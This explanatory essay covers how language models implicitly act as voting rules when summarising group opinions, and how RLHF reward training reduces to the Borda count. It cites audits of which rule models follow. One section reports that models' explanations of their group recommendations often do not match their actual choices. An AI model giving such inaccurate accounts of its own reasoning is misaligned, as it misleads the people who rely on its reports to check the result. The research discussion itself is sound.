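# How language models aggregate opinions when groups set norms

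## What is an aggregation rule, and where does a language model act as one?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the views of several people into one collective result. Elections, juries and committees use one. Social choice theory, the field that studies these rules, took shape in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. The classical rules take ballots as input, and each ballot is a single choice, a ranking or a set of grades.

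Many groups now collect free text instead. They ask people to write what they think about a policy, or about how an AI system should behave, and give the answers to a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write responses to prompts. The model returns a list of themes, a few representative opinions, or a collective statement, which is a text presented as the group's view. It thus combines individual opinions into a group result, as a voting rule would otherwise do. Often nobody has told the model which rule to apply, and the people who wrote the opinions cannot see which one it applied in effect. How much this matters depends on how much the choice of rule can change the result.

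### One profile, three winners

The theory starts from a preference profile, a list of every participant's preferences. Suppose nine people must choose a norm for an AI system that answers health questions. Under norm A, the system declines to discuss doses of medicine and refers the user to a doctor. Under norm B, it gives general information with a warning. Under norm C, it answers in full. Four people rank the norms A-B-C, three rank them C-B-A, and two rank them B-C-A.

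Plurality, the rule most elections use, counts only first choices. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot, and repeats until one option has a majority. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last.

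| Rule | Tally | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant runoff | B drops out and its two ballots pass to C: C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda count | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |

People's preferences are the same in every row. B is also the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Five people prefer it to A, and six prefer it to C. Plurality picks A, which loses to both B and C in head-to-head votes.

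In general, the theory does not establish that one answer, such as B here, is right and that the rules that choose differently are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate wins every head-to-head contest, the closest by 11 to 10, while another gets the most Borda points, 44 against 38, and which of the two should win is still disputed. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives one with 23 voters, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Borda puts C first, instant runoff puts A first, and ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest of these three majorities, puts B first.

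Basic fairness requirements do not settle the choice of rule either. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two people swap ballots. Neutrality requires that if two options swap places in every ranking, they also swap places in the result. Plurality, instant runoff and Borda all meet both requirements, provided they treat ties evenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with only two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds positively when voters move towards an option. This uniqueness does not hold with three or more options, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for ranking them can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable.

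Organisers sometimes give up one of these requirements on purpose. A two-thirds threshold for changing a norm breaks neutrality by favouring the existing norm. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, which breaks anonymity. If organisers make such a choice openly, they can defend it and participants can object to it.

All these rules take the list of options as given, so whoever writes the list can affect the result. This power is called agenda control. In the nine-person example, B finishes last under plurality, yet removing B from the list changes the plurality winner from A to C.

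A sequence of votes gives the person who makes the proposals even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes three voters who rank four policies, best first, as z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x. The policy in force is z, and an agenda setter wants w. She proposes y against z, then x against y, then w against x, and wins each vote by two to one. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z. The political scientist Richard McKelvey had described this manoeuvre in 1976 for voters who judge each proposal without looking ahead. Ali and colleagues prove that looking ahead does not protect voters when the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. The proof requires enough rounds and, for every policy except the setter's favourite, another policy that both she and a majority prefer. It also assumes that the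 setter has an aim of her own. When a language model drafts the options, the setter is most plausibly the organiser who writes the prompt, though a consistent slant in the model's drafts could also shape the outcome without anyone intending it.

### From free text to a collective statement

In social choice theory, an aggregation rule is any mapping from profiles of individual opinions to outcomes, whether or not anyone has written down instructions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Three voters, two options and the possibility of a tie already allow 6,561 different mappings, few of which have names. A model with a fixed prompt returns some text for any set of opinions, so it fits the definition even if its designers never thought about voting. If the model samples its words at random, it corresponds to a rule that draws the outcome by lottery, which social choice theorists also study.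 Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) take this idea furthest in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, where they model deployed AI systems themselves as social choice functions. They observe that developers usually aggregate conflicting preferences implicitly, or not at all.

Deliberation platforms are one setting where language models aggregate opinions. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes language models that summarise thousands of contributions, cluster them and look for agreement. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground.

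Language models also aggregate opinions in public consultations. The British government's tool Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, according to Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days*. Official guidance from July 2026, *Consult* (2026), announces a rollout across government in 2027.

AI companies also ask the public about the principles their models should follow. Anthropic did this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), and OpenAI did it for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

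Suppose the nine people each write a paragraph about medicine doses instead of ranking the three norms. A model can decide something at four points between their paragraphs and a collective statement.

When people give their opinions in prose, a language model may have to infer how each person ranks the options. One of the four people who favour A might write that she would rather the system stayed silent than got a dose wrong, though a clear warning would do for most users. That could mean A-B-C or B-A-C. If the model reads it as B-A-C, each norm has three first places and A loses its lead under plurality. On a ranked ballot, voters state their own rankings, and anyone can recount the ballots. If a model is only prompted to "summarise the group's view", there is no record of what it took each person to prefer, and it may never have considered each person's view separately.

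Processes that keep such a record can be checked. In Consult, the model proposes themes, officials correct them, and the model then assigns each response to the themes, according to BetaNews' *UK government uses AI 'Humphrey' tool to review consultation responses* (2025). *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers of a Scottish consultation left the assigned themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and that the remaining differences hardly affected which themes ranked highest. On the water review, the model's agreement with human reviewers was 0.79 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 between the human reviewers, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they concern themes, which carry less information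 than rankings. They still suggest that human readers are not a fully reliable standard for assigning themes either.

**Writing the candidate statements.** A printed ballot shows every option, and most elections have a public procedure for adding one. When a model drafts the options, near-duplicates become a practical problem. Suppose it writes norm A twice, as "decline to give doses" and as "send questions about doses to a doctor", and A's four supporters split evenly between the two wordings. C now wins under plurality with three first places against two for each of the others, although no opinion has changed. Social choice theorists call such options clones. Conitzer and colleagues expect clones to be common among chatbot responses and note that the Borda count also handles them badly.

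People can hold the same power to decide which options are considered. OpenAI asked participants in 19 countries to review prompts and responses that its staff had selected beforehand. Participants also rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. They could add their own criteria, but OpenAI states that nobody else saw these additions, so each received a rating only from the participant who wrote it. Outsiders know this because OpenAI described the procedure. When a model is simply prompted for a summary, there is no list of options to inspect, so outsiders can't see which ones it never considered.

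**Predicting who would support what.** Nobody can ask thousands of participants about every draft, so some systems predict their answers. In the nine-person example, suppose the two people with the ranking B-C-A never reply. Among the other seven, A wins under plurality, instant runoff and Borda. If a model fills in the two missing rankings correctly, the three rules give different results again, so whether the choice of rule matters depends on two predicted votes. People who read a summary may not be told that it rests partly on guesses about absent people, whereas in an election officials report the turnout and each voter knows how she voted.

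*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows participants its predictions of their views. A model conducts a 45-minute spoken interview, and a second model, GPT-4.1, then estimates from the transcript how strongly the person would support a proposal, from 0 to 100. Participants see their own predicted position among everyone else's, along with the average, and can dispute it. A final page reports a majority vote and the decision. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used this display rated the decisions as more legitimate, even though everyone faced outcomes that went against their stated preferences. The display also played recordings of other participants' experiences, which may have contributed more to the gain than the visible predictions did. Higher perceived legitimacy also doesn't show that the system counted opinions correctly,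 because a display could reassure people just as well when its predictions are wrong.

**Selecting or merging.** A voting rule ends with a chosen option and a published tally. A model writing a summary can instead produce a sentence that nobody proposed, and it can apply quite different rules without writing anything false. For example, these three sentences are all true of the nine people: "The largest group wants the system to decline"; "Nobody puts general information with a warning last"; "A majority prefers a full answer to a refusal". A reader of the first would adopt A, a reader of the second B, and a reader of the third C.

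*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about software that picks a few representative opinions from a large pool: its designer must choose which kind of opinion it favours. That choice still has to be made when it is left to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports that three models applied a named rule correctly in all 1,500 trials, but produced different collective outcomes from one another when nobody named a rule.

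Some critics object to the secrecy regardless of how good the result is. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing which arguments voters see before a poll, grants that an opaque system may rank arguments well. But it argues that a civic process that cannot show participants how it chose the arguments "has replaced procedural legitimacy with trust in an operator".

### The case for choosing the rule openly

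Conitzer and colleagues turned this concern into a programme for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, then train the language model to earn high predicted scores. The method assumes that one true reward function lies behind everyone's judgments and treats disagreement as noise. When evaluators really do disagree, fitting the reward model still merges their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues call this a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", and they cite work showing that some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. If so, developers have adopted a voting rule that few of them would say they chose, and whose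 result can change when near-identical options, or clones, are added.

Their remedy is to have a jury, instead of one evaluator, rank the candidate responses to each prompt. A stated function *F* combines the individual rankings into a collective one, *R* = *F*(*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ), and the reward model learns from *R*. A second version predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate a response and combines the predicted ratings with a stated function *W*. In both versions, an outsider can ask why the developer chose this *F* or *W*, run another on the same data and compare the results. The expected benefits are fairer treatment of a wider range of people, more accurate answers to factual questions because diverse groups overlook less, and broader acceptance of the resulting system.

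Publishing an aggregation rule may make it easier to game. If three evaluators truly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5, but the first evaluator can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. Keeping the rule secret might discourage this, but Conitzer and colleagues argue that such secrecy is no more dependable than computer security that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. They think it is better to choose a rule that is harder to game, such as the median, which stays at 6 whether the first evaluator reports 3 or 0. Their argument is convincing for ratings on a single scale, but it does not extend to rankings of three or more options. They acknowledge that with such rankings, a voter can sometimes benefit from a dishonest ballot under every reasonable voting rule.

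Another objection is that an open and fair procedure is not enough. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed exclusionary norms, and that the legitimacy of a process for making norms is distinct from the quality of the norms it produces. This is right, and it limits what any aggregation rule can achieve. But it does not support hidden aggregation, and the same paper criticises RLHF because the norms embedded in it remain largely invisible to the public.

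Conitzer and colleagues wrote a position paper without experiments. It does not show that systems trained with an explicit rule behave better, and it deliberately leaves open which rule to use. It claims at most that developers who merge conflicting judgments are already using some rule and should be able to name and defend it. With free text, an organiser who publishes only *F* can leave most of the result unexplained if a model inferred the rankings, drafted the options and supplied the missing votes. She would also have to publish the inferred profile and the list of options.

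## Which rule does a model follow when nobody names one?

An organiser can publish the aggregation rule behind a collective result only if she knows which rule was used. If she asked a model for a joint recommendation without naming a rule, she has only the model's choice, and a single choice usually fits several rules.

Researchers narrow the possibilities by constructing sets of opinions on which two known rules pick different winners, then checking which winner the model picks. Two rules that recur in this work use ratings. The additive rule picks the option with the highest sum of ratings, while the least-misery rule picks the option whose lowest individual rating is highest, to protect whoever would be least happy with the result.

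Yuxuan Du, an independent researcher, used this method in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, an audit of three models from August 2026. In one of its profiles, two users rate five options from 0 to 10:

| Option | First user | Second user | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

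The additive rule picks C with 10 points, although the first user gives it only 1. The least-misery rule picks D, because nobody rates it below 4. When the prompt left the method to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

Other rules would lead to the same choices, so GPT and Qwen may not have applied the additive rule, and Claude may not have applied the least-misery rule. A model that sided with the more enthusiastic user would also pick C, because C has the highest single rating. D has the highest product of ratings, 16 against 9 for C, and it wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5 if tied options share their points.

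Testing many profiles eliminates some of these candidates, but the results are still hard to interpret when a model's choices match different rules on different profiles. Suppose a model scores each option by adding its lowest rating to the sum of its ratings. D then beats C by 12 to 11. If the first user rated C at 2 instead of 1, C would win by 13 to 12, while the additive winner would still be C and the least-misery winner would still be D. The model would seem to switch between the additive and least-misery rules even though it always applied the same rule. Du therefore treats a match as a description of the choice and makes no claim about how the model arrived at it.

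### Three models, 18,000 responses

The audit consisted of two experiments with 1,000 profiles each. In the first, Du drew every rating at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10. The second used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, on a scale from half a star to five stars. Du paired users who had rated at least five of the same films and took five of those films for each pair. In each experiment, the two rules gave different winners on 600 profiles. The other 400 were controls. In 200 of them both users had the same favourite, and in the other 200 their favourites differed but the two rules gave the same winner.

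Each model received each profile with three versions of the request. In the first, the user didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings. In the second, the user kept that decision and told the model to ask before recommending anything if reasonable approaches would lead to different choices. In the third, the user left the decision to the model and asked for a brief explanation.

When the request left the decision open, the models rarely asked about it. On the conflict profiles, GPT recommended a single option in 93.3% of responses, Claude in 97.9% and Qwen in 96.1%. When the user delegated the decision, all three figures rose to 100%. When the user kept the decision, Claude and Qwen never committed to an option, and GPT did so once in 1,200 responses. The models explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose.

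The controls show that this instruction did more than make the models generally reluctant to recommend an option. When both users had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it in 100% of responses, Claude in 98.5% and Qwen in 82.8%. When the favourites differed but the two rules agreed, the rates were 1.0% for GPT, 65.3% for Claude and 20.3% for Qwen. GPT's caution in those cases is defensible, since a third rule might have picked another option. An organiser can therefore use a short instruction to make the choice of rule explicit, at least when the model has clean ratings.

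Without that instruction, the result depended heavily on the model. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive winner on conflict profiles. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery winner.

| Model | Random ratings, decision left open | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, decision left open | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
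| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

The three models do not share a default rule. An organiser who used GPT on the random ratings would almost always have got the additive winner, while one who used Claude on the film ratings would usually have got the least-misery winner. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models allocating resources strongly favour the greatest total benefit, even when this leads to severe inequality. Claude's results suggest that not every model does this on every task.

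Delegation moved Claude and Qwen towards the additive winner in both experiments. It moved GPT away from that winner on the random ratings but made no reliable difference on the film ratings. Unlike the open request, the delegating request gave permission and asked for an explanation, and either could have caused the shifts.

GPT's fall from 95.5% to 55.6% between the two kinds of ratings could happen without a change of rule. A fixed rule that weighs the sum against the lowest rating, like the one above, picks the additive winner when the sums are far apart and the least-misery winner when the lowest ratings are far apart. Random numbers and real film ratings may contain these two situations in different proportions. The audit did not test rules of this kind.

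Poor calculation does not explain the differences. When this audit named the rule to use, the models gave 1,500 correct answers, with each model applying both rules to 250 conflict profiles. The task is easy with only two users and five options, and accuracy can drop in larger groups.

Chance explains part of the variation. Du sent the same open request twice for 250 conflict profiles, and the second choice differed from the first in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen. Presenting the options as restaurants or travel plans changed between 14.4% and 24.0% of choices. A deterministic rule would always pick the same winner from identical ratings. Because the models sometimes pick a different one, an organiser who can rerun the request can keep the answer she prefers.

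If the models chose the additive winner about as often in the repeat runs as in the main experiment, the ratings must settle most of Claude's choices. If Claude had instead chosen by lottery on every profile, with a 43.9% chance of the additive winner, two runs would have differed about half the time. They differed in only 20.4% of cases. GPT's departures from the additive rule on random ratings could be mostly noise, since a lottery with a 95.5% chance of the additive winner would change the choice in 8.6% of repeats, close to the observed 8.0%.

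A model may also alternate between several rules. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted models' own choices between pairs of options better than a single ranking did. The paper did not study how models combine other people's preferences, so it offers only an analogy.

### What is a model's own account worth?

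An easier way to find out which rule a model used would be to ask it. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) compared models' explanations with their recommendations. The study used 1,500 fictitious groups of four people, whose members had random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. Four small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) each recommended ten items to the group and explained how it had chosen them.

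The researchers scored how closely each list matched the lists that four rules would produce. Besides the additive and least-misery rules, they used "most pleasure", which picks the items with the highest single ratings, and approval voting, which counts ratings above a threshold. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the top places on the list affect the score most.

Llama and Mistral came closest to the additive rule at every number of items, and so did Phi with 50 and 75 items. Gemma came closest to most pleasure with 25 items (0.95 to 0.91) and 50 items (0.84 to 0.82). These scores separate the rules less sharply than Du's conflict profiles, because an item that everyone rates highly does well under all four rules. With 25 items, for example, Llama's lists scored 0.92 for the additive rule and 0.82 for least misery, and even random lists scored 0.67.

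Most explanations mentioned averaging the ratings, which is compatible with the additive rule because averages and sums produce the same order when every member rates every item. But with 25 items, 74.2% of Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging even though its lists were closer to those of the most-pleasure rule.

Other explanations were too vague to check or mentioned further criteria. With 25 items, 76.2% of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 74.8% of Llama's explanations referred to similarity, and 63.8% of Mistral's referred to diversity. The items had numbers instead of names or descriptions, so the models could judge a list's diversity only from the ratings.

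The models' explanations may still be true despite these mismatches. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have balanced average ratings against similarity and diversity, which would help explain why their lists moved away from the additive ones as the number of items grew. But the models may instead have made more mistakes with 300 ratings than with 100 and then produced plausible reasons for the result. The comparison cannot separate these possibilities. Its labels are also approximate, because the researchers assigned them by matching keywords. The models are much weaker than those in Du's audit.

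*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing from a set of candidate solutions often selected a solution with a different property from the one they had intended to secure.

Still, a model's explanation can be accurate. On the profile in the first table, GPT and Qwen referred to the combined ratings and chose C, while Claude referred to the lowest rating and chose D. Anyone with the ratings can check those statements in a few seconds. Saying that a list contains items "well-liked by the group" is too vague to check. An explanation is therefore useful when it names a rule precisely enough for others to recompute the winner. Even then, it covers only one choice, and the next run may produce a different one. An organiser who wants a particular rule does better to name it in advance and check the result.

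### Reward models and the Borda count

For the reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers do not have to infer the rule from examples, because they can derive it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the annotators who compare responses disagree, the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof:

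1. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the share of annotators who prefer response *a* to response *b*, and set *P*(*a*, *a*) to one half. The Borda score of *a* is the average of *P*(*a*, *b*) over all responses *b*. It is the chance that a random annotator prefers *a* to a random response.
2. The reward model gives each response a score *r* and predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). The function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual comparisons most probable.
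3. At the best fit, a tiny change in *r*(*a*) brings no improvement, so the derivative of the training loss is zero. This condition works out to an equation: the average of σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) over all *b* equals the average of *P*(*a*, *b*). In other words, each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one, which is its Borda score.
4. Define *f*(*t*) as the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*b*)) over all *b*. This function is the same for every response, and it always increases with *t*. By step 3, the Borda score of *a* is *f*(*r*(*a*)). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse holds too.

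Suppose the nine people from the health example compare three answers, each written to follow one norm. Four people rank the norms A-B-C, three rank them C-B-A and two rank them B-C-A. The answer for B wins 5 of 9 comparisons against A and 6 of 9 against C, for an average win rate of 11/18. The answers for A and C each average 8/18. These averages are the Borda totals of 11, 8 and 8, divided by 18.

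The fitted scores are 0 for A and C and about 0.45 for B. This reward model predicts a tie between A and C, although five of the nine people prefer C. It also predicts that B beats each of the others 61% of the time, but the real figures are 56% and 67%. The three scores cannot reproduce all three results, so training preserves each answer's average win rate instead.

B is also the Condorcet winner in this example, but reward training can rank a Condorcet winner second. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of annotators prefer *a* to *b*, 60% prefer *a* to *c*, and 90% prefer *b* to *c*. On average, *a* wins 60% of comparisons against the other two responses and *b* wins 65%, so the reward model ranks *b* first, although a majority prefers *a* to *b*.

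The Borda count also differs from the additive rule, because a comparison does not record how much someone cares. Suppose half the annotators would gain 3 points from *b* instead of *a*, and the other half would lose 1. The additive rule picks *b*. If the gain were 1 and the loss 3, it would pick *a*. The comparisons split evenly in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can always find the additive winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though the few who need it lose far more than the others gain.

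#### When the proof applies

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn responses and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training departs from these assumptions in ways that can change the rule.

The Borda score is an average over the pool of responses, so developers influence the ranking by choosing which responses enter it, and near-duplicates can also shift the ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Among the nine people, B then wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so C moves ahead of A.

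*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites another such result, by Xiao and colleagues. If each comparison gets a label from only one evaluator, reward training respects pairwise majorities and selects a Condorcet winner when there is one. Identifying the rule therefore requires knowing both the loss function and how the developers collected and processed the labels.

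Limits on the reward model itself can cause worse errors. In practice, one set of parameters determines the scores of all responses, so raising one score changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear reward model can rank *b* above *a* even when every annotator prefers *a*. Training gives most weight to common comparisons and to those between very different responses, so it can misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

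A more flexible model can still overrule a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks whose parameters are suitably bounded. They also found conditions under which linear models respect unanimity, chiefly that the comparisons evenly cover all directions of difference between options. The examples are constructed and the conditions are idealised, so these results don't show how often real reward models overrule a unanimous preference.

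The Borda result describes how training combines annotators' judgements about responses. Even where it holds exactly, it does not imply that the finished chatbot will apply the Borda count to nine opinions in a prompt. If annotators had compared summaries of those opinions, the reward model would combine the annotators' views about the summaries, and the nine people would have no vote unless they were among the annotators.

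#### Changing the loss to change the rule

Since the rule follows from the training loss and the labels, developers can try to obtain another rule by changing the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose a loss for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. Each contradicted judgement adds at most 1 to their loss, whereas the standard loss keeps growing as the reward model becomes more confident in an order that an annotator rejected. As a smoothing parameter shrinks towards zero, minimising their loss becomes the same as minimising the number of contradictions. For the nine people, the resulting ranking is B-C-A, which contradicts 11 of their 27 pairwise judgements.

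They propose a second loss for the Copeland rule, but the proof is weaker. It shows that training on one pair alone favors the majority's choice, which the standard loss also does. It does not show that training on many pairs at once produces the Copeland ranking. As the smoothing and the penalty on large scores approach zero, this loss weights each pair by the size of its majority, as the Kemeny rule does. The Copeland rule instead counts a 5 to 4 win the same as a 9 to 0 win.

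An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five to nine options, with a separate score for each option. The standard loss often failed to rank a Condorcet winner first, while the Kemeny loss always did so in the tests that mixed groups with different preferences. They did not train a language model, so it is unclear how closely one would follow the intended rule when all responses share one set of parameters.

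Halpern and colleagues describe another proposal, by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which weights the standard loss so that responses with many near-duplicates count less. This protects the ranking against repeated wordings, but developers must still decide how to measure similarity between responses.

Nash learning from human feedback, another method in their survey, uses pairwise comparisons instead of a single score per response. It trains a model to produce responses that win at least half of their comparisons with those of any rival model. In its ideal form, it returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose *a* in the 60-60-90 example. If the majorities form a cycle, it draws from several responses by lottery.

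### From ten ratings to hundreds of paragraphs

Du's audit gave the models ten numbers per profile, which left no room for misunderstanding what anyone preferred. When opinions are written in prose, a surprising result can come from the rule or from a misreading of the opinions, and the output alone does not show which. The additive rule also needs ratings on a common scale. A model would have to decide how many points "I'd be uneasy about this" subtracts from an option, and whether two writers mean the same thing by it.

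Du's results also cannot show whether a model favours the larger side, because two people cannot split into a majority and a minority. The least-misery rule becomes much less useful in a large group. If each of 300 people had an independent 5% chance of giving an option the lowest possible rating, the chance that nobody did would be about one in five million. Nearly every option would then have the same lowest rating, so the rule could not choose between them. A model that often matches this rule for two people must use some other method for 300, which the audit does not identify.

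A model's choices from a fixed list do not predict what it will write. In the allocation tasks of *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, models gave the solution with the highest total welfare far more often when they selected from a list than when they had to produce a solution themselves. The same gap could appear with collective statements, which a model also has to produce itself.

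A comparable test for prose would need ratings that the model never sees. Participants could write their opinions and also rate a fixed set of statements. Researchers could then assemble groups for which two rules favour different statements, and give the model only the written opinions. They could then ask the participants which of the two statements the model's summary resembles more.

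## Can a model carry out a voting rule it is told to use?

An organiser who names a rule in advance still depends on the model to carry it out correctly. If participants submitted ratings or rankings, the model only has to calculate a winner, but if they wrote paragraphs, it first has to turn each one into a ballot. An organiser who pastes hundreds of paragraphs into a prompt and adds "use the Borda count" asks for both steps at once and gets a winner without seeing any ballots. A model can be good at one step and bad at the other, so each needs its own evidence.

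### Calculating a winner from ratings

Du's three models made no mistakes when the prompt named the rule, but each profile contained only ten ratings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested profiles of 10 to 400 ratings. They generated 1,000 artificial groups of two, four or eight members. Each member gave 5, 10, 25 or 50 items random ratings from 0 to 10. For each group, the prompt described one of four rules: additive, least misery, most pleasure or approval voting.

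The researchers used four small models that run on a local computer. Phi4 found a correct winner for 83% of the groups, Mistral for 73%, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for 56% each. Phi4 was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, but all four models became less accurate from 100 ratings onwards.

The layout of the ratings also mattered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Phi4 for groups with 50 items.

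| Number of ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by user | Plain table | Grouped by item, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 59 | 58 | 93 |
| 200 | 53 | 24 | 45 | 92 |
| 400 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 71 |

All four rules compare items, so grouping by item puts each item's ratings side by side. When the ratings are grouped by user, the model has to collect each item's ratings from several places, which probably explains the lower scores.

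The worked examples helped most. Each prompt included three further groups with 50 items, along with the correct winner under the same rule. These examples added 700 ratings to the prompt, so the original prompt's length alone cannot explain why the model failed without them. Phi4 seems to have been more capable than its first scores indicated, and the examples may have shown it how to do the task. Asking for an explanation or replacing the item numbers with film titles made little difference.

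When several items tied for first place, Waterschoot and colleagues accepted any answer that included at least one of them, and they note that a stricter standard would lower the results. This generous scoring also makes the rules harder to compare. Across all four models, accuracy was 82% for most pleasure, 69% for approval voting, 62% for the additive rule and 58% for least misery, but most pleasure produces many ties. If eight people rate 50 items at random in whole numbers, about 27 items will have at least one 10, so a blind guess will be right more than half the time. Mistral also benefited from the scoring because it named 3.8 items on average, while the true lists averaged 2.9.

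These models are much less capable than those of 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would handle 400 ratings. Du's perfect scores are not conclusive either. A consultation in which 300 people rate 20 options produces 6,000 ratings, so an organiser would need to test the model on profiles of that size.

### Rules with several rounds

Under the four rules above, each item's score depends only on its own ratings. Instant runoff is more sensitive to mistakes because each elimination changes which choice counts on some of the remaining ballots. A small mistake in the first round can remove the wrong option and make all the later rounds wrong. The Schulze method, which compares options through chains of head-to-head majorities, also requires many intermediate results. A model that adds ratings correctly may still fail at instant runoff or the Schulze method.

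*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark that could show whether models understand how a voting rule turns ballots into a winner. A model plays one of five voters and is given that voter's true preferences, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order. The rules are plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would give the voter a better result than an honest ballot.

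The nine people from the health example show why such a task requires a voter to work through the eliminations. Under instant runoff, the winner is norm C, the last choice of the four people who rank the norms A-B-C. If one of them reports B-A-C instead, each norm has three first places. B then wins if the tie-breaking order removes A or C first, and she prefers B to C. If she reports A-C-B, C still wins. The benchmark counts a dishonest ballot that doesn't help the voter as a near miss if a different ballot would have helped. Frequent near misses would suggest that a model votes strategically without being able to simulate the rule.

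The paper describes the test design and reports scores for simple baselines but not for language models, so it does not yet show whether models understand voting rules. In elections where some ballot would get the voter a better result than voting honestly, a voter who picks valid ballots at random finds one 22% of the time. The rate is 30% for instant runoff and 13% for Borda, so a model that scored 30% under both rules would be no better than chance at instant runoff but well above chance at Borda. A model that votes honestly may understand the rule and decline to exploit it, so asking it for the winner would be a more direct test.

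### Turning prose into ballots

The closest well-studied task to extracting ballots is stance detection, in which a model decides whether a text favours a given target, opposes it or is neutral. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with their reasoning modes switched off. On 3,006 pairs of English texts and targets, GPT-5.6 matched the reference label in 78.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 74.8%. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, the figures were 74.7% and 72.5%.

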